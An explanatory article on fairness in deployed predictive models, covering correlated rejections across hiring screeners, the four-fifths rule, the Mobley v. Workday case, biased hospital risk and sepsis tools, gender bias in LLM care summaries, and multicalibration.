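Employers or landlords that use the same model can all wrongly reject the same people. Suppose 100 good applicants each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's screener wrongly rejects a fifth of them, for a total of 200 wrong rejections. If the screeners err independently, an applicant gets two rejections and eight interviews on average, and her chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten employers use the same model in the same way, the same 20 people get all 200 rejections.

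When every employer screens out the same people, no single employer is doing worse, so the harm is hard to see from inside one company. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the main moral objection, which Kathleen Creel and her co-authors developed. The objection is that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap, workable alternative would exclude fewer people, rather than just different ones.

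Real screeners fall between these extremes. Bommasani and colleagues obtained data on 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each job compared their play with that of current employees. The models, which were not language models, recommended against 41.8% of applications on average.

| Share of applicants rejected for every job | If decisions were independent | Observed | If every job gave the same verdict |
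|---|---|---|---|
| Applied for 4 jobs | about 3% | 10% | about 42% |
| Applied for 10 jobs | about 0.02% | 4% | about 42% |

The "independent" and "same verdict" columns are rough calculations from the average rejection rate. Bommasani and colleagues used each job's own rejection rate for a more careful comparison, and also found far more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent invented applications to 108 large American companies, and the number rejected everywhere was close to what chance predicts.

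Few applicants were rejected for every job that the vendor pymetrics screened. When researchers applied 495 of its models to 939 people, each person was recommended by at least 52. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. A simulated applicant had to apply for 25 jobs to reduce the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Different models often make the same mistakes, so employers may not avoid the problem by choosing different providers. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and colleagues, 2023) found that deployed systems in several fields tended to fail the same people, and that improving the models mostly didn't help. The difficulty of the cases explained only part of this. Bone and colleagues report that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg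 and colleagues, 2025) found high exclusion rates in hiring even with a variety of language models, with some applicants rejected by all of them.

Language models from different companies can make strongly correlated errors. On 568 forecasting questions in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The study tested forecasting rather than hiring, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training, but their errors were clearly not independent.

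Bone and colleagues tested ten models, each from a different provider, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten usually preferred the other candidate. About 1% of applicants would be excluded if the models chose by independent coin tosses, and about half if the models were identical. The actual share was 5.6% before the providers' later training and 17.3% after it.

Most of that increase may be harmless or even welcome, because the trained models agreed more about skills and experience. The study did not establish which of the excluded applicants would have been good at the job, so we don't know how many of the 17.3% were wrongly excluded. The difference between age groups is more worrying, because the trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants but only 14.5% of younger ones with the same skills and experience.

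### What the four-fifths rule can and cannot detect

Under the four-fifths rule, an American employer may face an investigation if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. If an employer interviews 60 of 100 white applicants and 42 of 100 Black applicants, the selection rate for Black applicants is only 70% of the rate for white applicants. Interviewing 50 Black applicants would raise that figure to 83%, which is above the threshold. A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify its selection method.

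The rule appeals to vendors because it gives one number, which they can calculate without knowing who would have done the job well. Pymetrics used it even though the most common city among its applicants was London. The company asked applicants about race using the US government's categories, which group people from India and China together as "Asian". A ratio based on those categories can't reveal bias between Indian and Chinese applicants, or bias based on caste.

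A vendor with many customers also has to decide which applications to count together. Across all its jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. But the American guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide a problem, as in this invented example:

| Recommended | Black applicants | White applicants | Lower rate divided by higher |
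|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each job separately. Of the 772 jobs with enough Black applicants to test, 10.6% failed the rule for them, even after correcting for the number of tests. The jobs that failed received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* estimates that equal recommendation rates would have advanced 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to let vendors pool data from several employers, which could hide the failures the audits are meant to find.

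The ratio can also obscure large differences in rejection rates when most people pass. If a screener accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, which easily satisfies the rule, yet the second group's rejection rate is five times as high. The rule also doesn't show how often a screener rejects qualified people, or whether the same person has been rejected by ten companies. Its legal future is uncertain. A 2025 executive order from President Trump questioned the principle behind it, that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects alone.

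### Whether a vendor answers for its customers' decisions

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and that every employer turned him down. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

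In July 2024 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed much of the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed over part of their traditional job of rejecting candidates to Workday's software. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates or whether Workday is liable.

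A good practical reason to hold vendors responsible is that a vendor with many customers can check whether the same people are being rejected everywhere, and can change the model for all its customers at once. An employer sees only its own applicants, so it cannot know whether the people it rejects are also being rejected elsewhere.

The agent theory fits the provider of a general language model less well than it fits Pymetrics, which built a model for each job and returned a recommendation. A company that only rents out a language model may not know that a customer is using it to hire, and the customer writes the prompt that may introduce the bias. If courts look at who took over the task of rejecting people, responsibility will probably fall on the employer, or on the vendor that turned the model into a screener. EU law instead gives both providers and deployers of hiring systems duties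 in advance. An American court would still need evidence of how a particular prompt affected applicants, so someone must have kept the prompt, the model version and the rejected applications.

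## Clinical prediction tools sold to many hospitals

Hospitals also use software to select people, though usually to offer them extra help. A prediction tool calculates a risk score from a patient's records, and staff look first at those with the highest scores. The provider has to decide what the score will predict and assume that a model built on some hospitals' records will work at others. One widely sold American product predicted the wrong thing, and another was much less accurate at other hospitals than its developer had reported.

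### A score that predicted spending

The first product helps health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the tool using data that outsiders rarely get: its inputs, its scores and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

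Black patients at the automatic cut-off had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

The cause was that the provider had trained the tool to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It used cost because sicker people generally cost more, but cost also depends on how much care a person gets. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured patients can still have trouble getting time off work or transport to the clinic. Earlier research also points to Black patients' distrust of the health system and to doctors who treat them differently. Obermeyer and colleagues did not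 measure how much each of these factors contributed.

Suppose two patients each receive $8,000 of medical care a year. One has three chronic conditions and sees a specialist whenever she needs to. The other has four, but skips appointments because she would lose a day's pay by going. A tool that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score, although the second patient is sicker.

The tool passed the obvious fairness checks because it did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally accurately for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A hospital that tested only the tool's cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

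This is measurement bias, and more representative data would not have fixed it. Records from another million Black patients would have shown the same low spending, so the model would have learned to predict that spending more precisely.

### What a different target changed

The researchers estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the group put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real tool could not match this result, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a tool would have to predict.

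A more practical experiment trained three new models on the same records, changing only the target:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% |

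Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and the patients selected by the illness model accounted for almost as much of that avoidable spending as those selected by the cost model. They accounted for less of the total spending, which is the best argument for predicting cost, since the programmes are partly meant to save money.

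When the researchers contacted the provider, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new prediction target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That reduction was measured on past data, and in 2019 the researchers and the provider were still working on a version for customers.

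Doctors' judgement had done little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random, a difference that could be due to chance, and 26.9% if those with the most predicted illness had been picked.

Diagnosis counts are also an imperfect measure of illness, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap in illness was wider than the study found. Checking a target doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared the three possible targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and identified the least biased one.

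### The sepsis warning that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that regularly updates every patient's sepsis risk score and alerts staff when the score is high. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals later used the model.

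Researchers usually use the *area under the curve* (AUC) to measure how well such a model separates patients. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive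 Modeling in Intensive Care*.

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, so for every 1,000 stays these rates work out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 23 | 169 |
| Model raised no alert | 47 | 761 |

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and would still have had no warning about two thirds of the cases. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

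### Why the results fell

Part of the drop came from a difference in how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical signs instead.

Timing also mattered because the first version used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics at noon, the patient's score may jump 15 minutes later. A test that counts this as a successful prediction credits the model with the doctor's suspicion. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, which removed some of the easiest predictions.

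A later study of nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very ill. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests (0.5 is no better than chance).

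A model can only use what staff have entered so far. Epic warns that the newer version of its sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. For this reason, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at another when they tested that version in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The speed of a hospital's laboratory can therefore affect how many patients benefit from the model.

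None of these studies shows how much of the drop each cause explains.

### What Epic changed

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version applied the same fixed weights at every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees and is trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and customers can train it further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

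Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems, on about 227,000 patient encounters. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the new model would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
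| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better at all four sites than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a single threshold would not have suited every site. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

False alarms remain a serious problem. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts for the same patient.

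The study may overstate the model's performance for two reasons. All four health systems had trained the model on their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs as sold. Doctors also saw the model's alerts during the study, which may have prompted them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

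### Whether some groups lost more than others

The cost-predicting tool predicted costs accurately but was unfair to Black patients. Outside tests of the sepsis model have shown a general loss of accuracy and large differences between hospitals, but they have not shown that it works worse for patients of one race or sex.

Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for such differences in the second version and found that performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departure from that pattern linked to age, sex, race or ethnicity. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men.

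These results are reassuring, but both teams compared groups mainly by AUC, which measures only how well the model ranks patients within a group. If a model scored every patient in one group 10 points too low, that group's AUC would stay the same, but a hospital using the same threshold for all patients would miss more of that group's cases.

The other gap, which resembles the problem with cost, is that Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis went untreated were left out. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, a model trained on this definition could learn to miss it in that group too, and a test that used the same definition would not reveal the problem.

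### How a hospital can test a model on its own patients

Mass General Brigham's trial is a good example of local validation, which means checking a bought model on a customer's own patients before relying on it. The full process has six steps:

1. **Connect the model to local records.** Staff matched its inputs to the hospitals' own data and trained it on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023.
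2. **Run it silently.** From March to August 2024 the model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians could not see the scores. Their decisions therefore could not be a response to the alerts.
3. **Compare the scores with what happened.** The researchers tried three definitions of sepsis. Among the same 198,494 encounters, one definition found 5,832 cases and another only 2,366. They also checked scores from before staff had acted. When they used only those that preceded an order for lactate, a blood test for suspected sepsis, the AUC under the first definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.
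4. **Check each group.** As well as the AUC, a hospital should count the cases missed and the false alarms in each group at the threshold it plans to use.
5. **Recalibrate the scores or change the threshold.** At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases under the first definition, and about one flagged encounter in nine was a true case. A hospital that found this too many false alarms could raise the threshold.
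6. **Keep monitoring.** The researchers recalculated the AUC every week and found no decline during the trial. A hospital has to continue after it switches on the alerts, since its patients, staff and software will change.

Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to match observed risk. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. If 20% of the patients who scored 60 turned out to have sepsis, the hospital could relabel that score as 20%. Relabeling keeps patients in the same order, so it can't fix a model that ranks sick patients below healthy ones. Fixing the ranking requires retraining the model or choosing a better outcome for it to predict.

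Small hospitals may not have enough patients to check how well a tool works for each group. The two smallest hospitals in the trial, which serve remote areas, together had 102 sepsis cases in more than five months. If a tenth of those patients belonged to one minority, the hospitals would have had about ten cases to judge by, and the difference between missing two and missing four could easily be chance. Small hospitals could pool their results, or the provider could pool them. Mathematicians have also looked for ways to build a model whose scores stay reliable in a new population.

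### Which hospitals do the testing

In January 2025, Nong and colleagues published a study in *Health Affairs* on hospitals' local testing of predictive models. The study draws on 2,425 American hospitals' responses to a 2023 survey, the University of Minnesota reports. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

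Testing was more common at hospitals that had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals using a model from their records supplier were less likely to test it. These hospitals know the least about how the model was made. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive models at all.

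The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that testing isn't required. The 2024 round of the survey suggests some improvement. In it, 57% of hospitals with predictive models said they checked most or all of them for bias, up from 44% a year earlier. Hospitals reported their own practices, and a check for bias could range from a full comparison of missed cases to a look at one average.

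### Milder words for women's needs

Health and care organisations now also use general language models, often to write or summarise notes. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 31.5% of American hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2024. A summary can influence who gets help, even though it contains no score, if a care manager uses it to decide how urgent a case is.

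In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics took real notes on 617 older people from a London council and made a male and a female version of each, identical except for gender. He left out notes that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

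Google's Gemma described women's needs in milder terms. One man had a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility. The summary of the same notes about a woman read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, a man had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "health complications". These are the counts for some of the words that differed:

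| Times Gemma used the word | Summaries about men | Summaries about women |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 18 | 1 |
| unable | 373 | 276 |
| complex | 167 | 105 |
| despite | 478 | 753 |

Gemma mostly left out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men. Rickman checked all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a term that was not in the notes.

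The quoted pairs are among the starkest, but on average Gemma used only about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women. Rickman didn't test whether care managers would give the women less help after reading the summaries. In-person assessments might correct some of the difference, though he doubts they would remove all of it.

Meta's Llama 3, which is similar to Gemma in size and age, showed no significant gender difference on any measure. The two older models, from 2019, showed some differences but fewer than Gemma, so newer models are not necessarily fairer. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision.

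Llama 3's good result may not hold for other tasks. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material. Both main models in his test date from 2024, and providers have since released many others. He has published his code, so a council could run the same comparison on its own notes before buying a model and again whenever the provider changes it.

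## Multicalibration and the search for a guarantee that holds for every customer

Every customer that tests a model on its own records repeats work that others have already done. It would be simpler for the provider to prove once that the model is fair everywhere, but an invented example shows why this can't be done for some kinds of fairness.

A screening service catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else in both groups it serves. At one customer, 30% of each group are true cases. At another, true cases make up 30% of the first group but only 5% of the second.

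| Out of 1,000 people | 30% are true cases | 5% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 50 |
| True cases flagged | 240 | 40 |
| Other people flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 240 of 310, or 77% | 40 of 135, or 30% |

At the first customer, 77% of flags are correct in each group. At the second, 77% are correct in one group and 30% in the other. The service therefore fails a test of equal positive predictive value at the second customer, even though the provider has changed nothing and the error rates are still equal.

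### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the provider wanted 77% of flags to be right in the 5% group too, while still catching 80% of its true cases. It could then wrongly flag only about 12 of the 950 people in that group who are not true cases, or 1.2%. People who are not true cases would be eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the 5% group.

Alexandra Chouldechova put this relationship into an equation in 2017. If p is the share of a group who are true cases (its base rate), then:

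False positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that never raises a false alarm.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. They considered three requirements: the score is calibrated in each group, true cases get the same average score in both groups, and so does everyone else. The core of the proof is short. Call the average score of true cases a and that of everyone else b. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate, so p = pa + (1 − p)b. Rearranged, this is:

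b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p)

If a and b are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, but the right side differs whenever the base rates do. So all three requirements can hold only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. This is why the lender's score in the first section was calibrated for both groups but had very different false positive rates.

In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) argue that when fairness measures conflict, calibration is often the one to keep. They imagine a forecast, made a year ahead, that gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A could complain that the forecast gave her city's sunny days a higher chance of rain than B's. But nobody could have known in advance which of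 A's days would be sunny, so the different error rates are not evidence of bias. The researchers accept that a society may sometimes want to equalise error rates anyway, to correct for past discrimination.

Ordinary people don't always want equality either. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three combined systems: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the 88% and 78%. When participants could see such a difference between the single-race models, they tended to rate the combined system that kept it as fairer. This is odd, because the first system is better for Race B and no worse for Race A.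 Some participants may have been judging which result was believable. Many came from computer science mailing lists and data-science groups, so their views may not represent those of patients.

### What multicalibration adds

Calibration alone is a weak protection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which half the people are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to. A model that gives everyone in the group a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated. If the outcome is repaying a loan, the half who would repay have good reason to object, especially if the bank could have told the two halves apart.

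Multicalibration is their remedy. It requires the scores to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. In symbols, for every group S on the list and every score v:

| E[ y − f(x) | x is in S and f(x) = v ] | ≤ α

Here x is what the model knows about a person, f(x) is the person's score and y is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. E means the average over the people described after the bar, and α is the largest error allowed. With α set to 0.05, the women over 60 who score 30% must have an actual rate between 25% and 35%, and the same goes for rural women, diabetics and every other group on the list. (The full definition tolerates larger errors for a small fraction of each group.)

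The list of groups can be very long. It might include every group that four attributes can describe, such as rural women over 60 with diabetes. A provider doesn't have to decide in advance which of these groups deserve protection.

The algorithm corrects an existing model in four steps:

1. Sort people by score into narrow bands.
2. For each sufficiently large combination of a group and a band, compare the average score with the share of people who had the outcome.
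3. If the two differ by more than α, shift the scores of everyone in that combination by the difference.
4. Start again with the new scores, and stop when no combination is off by more than α.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a score of 20% and 200 of them fall ill, so the score looks right. But the patients over 75 are at much higher risk than the others:

| Patients who score 20% | Number | Fell ill | Actual rate |
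|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| 75 or under | 750 | 100 | 13.3% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The algorithm finds that the scores for patients over 75 are 20 points too low and raises them to 40%. The 750 patients left in the 20% band now have scores nearly 7 points too high, so a later correction lowers them to 13.3%. The older patients have also joined others who already scored 40%, which may leave that band miscalibrated, so the algorithm has to check everything again.

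The corrections can't go on forever, because each one makes the scores more accurate. One way to measure accuracy is to square the difference between each person's score and outcome and add up the results. For the 250 older patients, the total is 100 × 0.8² + 150 × 0.2² = 70 before the correction and 100 × 0.6² + 150 × 0.4² = 60 afterwards. In general, closing a gap of d for n people reduces the total by at least n × d², which here is 250 × 0.2² = 10.

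The average squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections has a limit. If everyone starts with a score of 50%, the average squared error is 0.25. If each correction covers at least 1% of people and closes a gap of at least 5 percentage points, it reduces that average by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

The same argument means that multicalibration, unlike many fairness fixes, need not make a model less accurate. It does make the model more complicated, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) adds that the software has to save every correction as a rule and apply the rules in sequence to each new person's score, a practical detail missing from the original instructions.

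Multicalibration can let each customer choose a fairness measure, though it doesn't resolve the conflict between measures. According to *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022), a customer can turn suitable scores into decisions that meet any of several fairness rules by adjusting one number per group, even if the groups overlap. Ten overlapping groups can form 1,024 combinations, but the customer needs to adjust only ten numbers. This answers part of Lewicki and colleagues' argument, because the provider no longer has to pick one fairness measure for every customer.

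### How it can carry over to new populations

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that multicalibration can also help with distribution shift. Suppose a provider builds a model to predict a disease at a hospital where 20% of patients are old and the rest are young. The disease affects 40% of the old and 15% of the young, or 20% of patients overall, so a model that gives everyone a score of 20% is right on average. At another hospital with the same rates in each age group, 60% of patients are old. The overall rate there is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%, so the model's scores are 10 points too low on average. A model that is right on average for the old and the young separately would predict an average of 30% there without retraining.

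Statisticians usually handle such a shift by reweighting the first hospital's records to resemble the second's. They would give each old patient a weight of three and each young patient a weight of one half. But they need data from each new hospital to work out its weights.

Kim and colleagues put the weights into the multicalibration requirement instead. If w(x) is the weight that makes the first population look like the second, then:

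Average error at the new hospital = average of w(x) × (y − f(x)) at the old one

If the provider has kept the right-hand side below α for every set of weights on a long list, the average error will be below α at any hospital whose weights are on the list, even if the provider has never seen that hospital. This uses multiaccuracy, a weaker form of multicalibration that doesn't bound the error at each score level separately.

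The result requires that people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both places. The new population also can't include kinds of people who were missing from the old one, because weighting can't make up for missing records. Finally, the weights have to be on the list or close to something on it, and the further away they are, the larger the possible error.

Even then, the theorem covers only the average over a population, so a health authority could rely on it to estimate how many patients will need a bed, but a hospital could not use it to tell whether it will miss more Black patients than white ones. Later, *HappyMap* (2023) extended the approach to prediction and to measures of uncertainty, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) includes a theorem under which the scores stay multicalibrated to some extent in the new population. Both still cover only changes in who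 the people are and assume that the link between inputs and outcomes stays the same.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on two American health surveys linked to death records. They trained models on one survey and used them to estimate the share of people in the other who would die within 15 years. The overall 15-year death rates in the two surveys were far apart, at 27.7% and 17.6%.

| Error in the estimated death rate, in percentage points | Rate copied from the first survey | Ordinary model | Multicalibrated model |
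|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 8.6 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Hispanic people | 8.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Black people | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The multicalibrated model had smaller errors than the ordinary model for every group the researchers list except people aged 75 and over, for whom the error rose from 0.5 points to 2.2. The researchers nonetheless describe its errors as consistently smaller. The ordinary model had already removed most of the error overall, so the extra gain was fairly small.

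The researchers also tested the method on predicting who had voted in 2014, using artificial and increasingly extreme shifts between two sets of survey respondents. A version that searched for errors with a linear formula did well, but one that searched with decision trees made considerable errors unless a decision tree had also produced the shift. A provider that doesn't know its future customers therefore has to guess what kind of shift to prepare for.

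### What breaks the guarantee

The first condition is the easiest to violate. In the screening example, the second group's rate might be only 5% because its members at that customer are younger. If age is an input, a good score will be lower for younger people and remain accurate. But the disease might instead be rarer in that area, even among people with the same age and test results. The inputs would not capture this difference, so the scores would be too high however carefully the provider had multicalibrated them. The same problem arises when a customer defines the outcome differently, as hospitals do with sepsis.

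In medicine, several things often change together from one setting to another. Jessica Schrouff and colleagues used statistical tests on skin images and electronic health records in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) to find which parts of the data had changed between settings. They found more complicated shifts than researchers usually assume. A method designed for a change in patients' ages, for example, may fail if the hospital also treats different diseases and uses different cameras. Their tests can help diagnose such a failure, but they need data from the new setting, which the provider was hoping to do without.

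Multicalibration also can't correct a badly chosen outcome. Multicalibrating the care-management tool would only have made its predictions of spending more precise for many smaller groups, and hospitals would still have passed over sicker Black patients. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address unfair data.

Multicalibration doesn't protect groups missing from its list. A hiring model can't be multicalibrated for speakers of a dialect if nothing in its records indicates dialect. The list also can't include every possible group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that any imperfect model fails for the group of people it got wrong.

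Small groups are a problem even when they are on the list, because chance alone can produce large differences, as with a small hospital's few sepsis cases. An algorithm that "corrects" these differences is fitting noise. Greater precision also requires much more data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, report that the best possible method needs data in proportion to 1/α³, where α is the allowed error, and that standard correction methods need at least 1/α⁴. Halving the allowed error therefore takes about 8 times as much data at best, and 16 times or more with the standard methods.

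### Whether it beats ordinary training

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between scores and outcomes, for the worst-served group. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that adjusts the score scale the same way for every group.

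| Calibration error of the worst-served group | Ordinary training | Better of two multicalibration algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical visits, simple neural network | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Medical visits, naive Bayes (a crude model) | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Toxic comments, small language model | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Amazon reviews, neural network | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

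Multicalibration usually helped little on tables of records about people, such as census or credit data, when the model already had good overall calibration. The improvement in the first row of the table is small and could be chance. Mortgage applications were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07 for several kinds of model. Multicalibration helped more with images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests.

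The older method often did nearly as well, and it did better on toxic comments, the task Jigsaw built Perspective for. This is probably because all the groups shared much of the error, so correcting the whole scale helped each of them.

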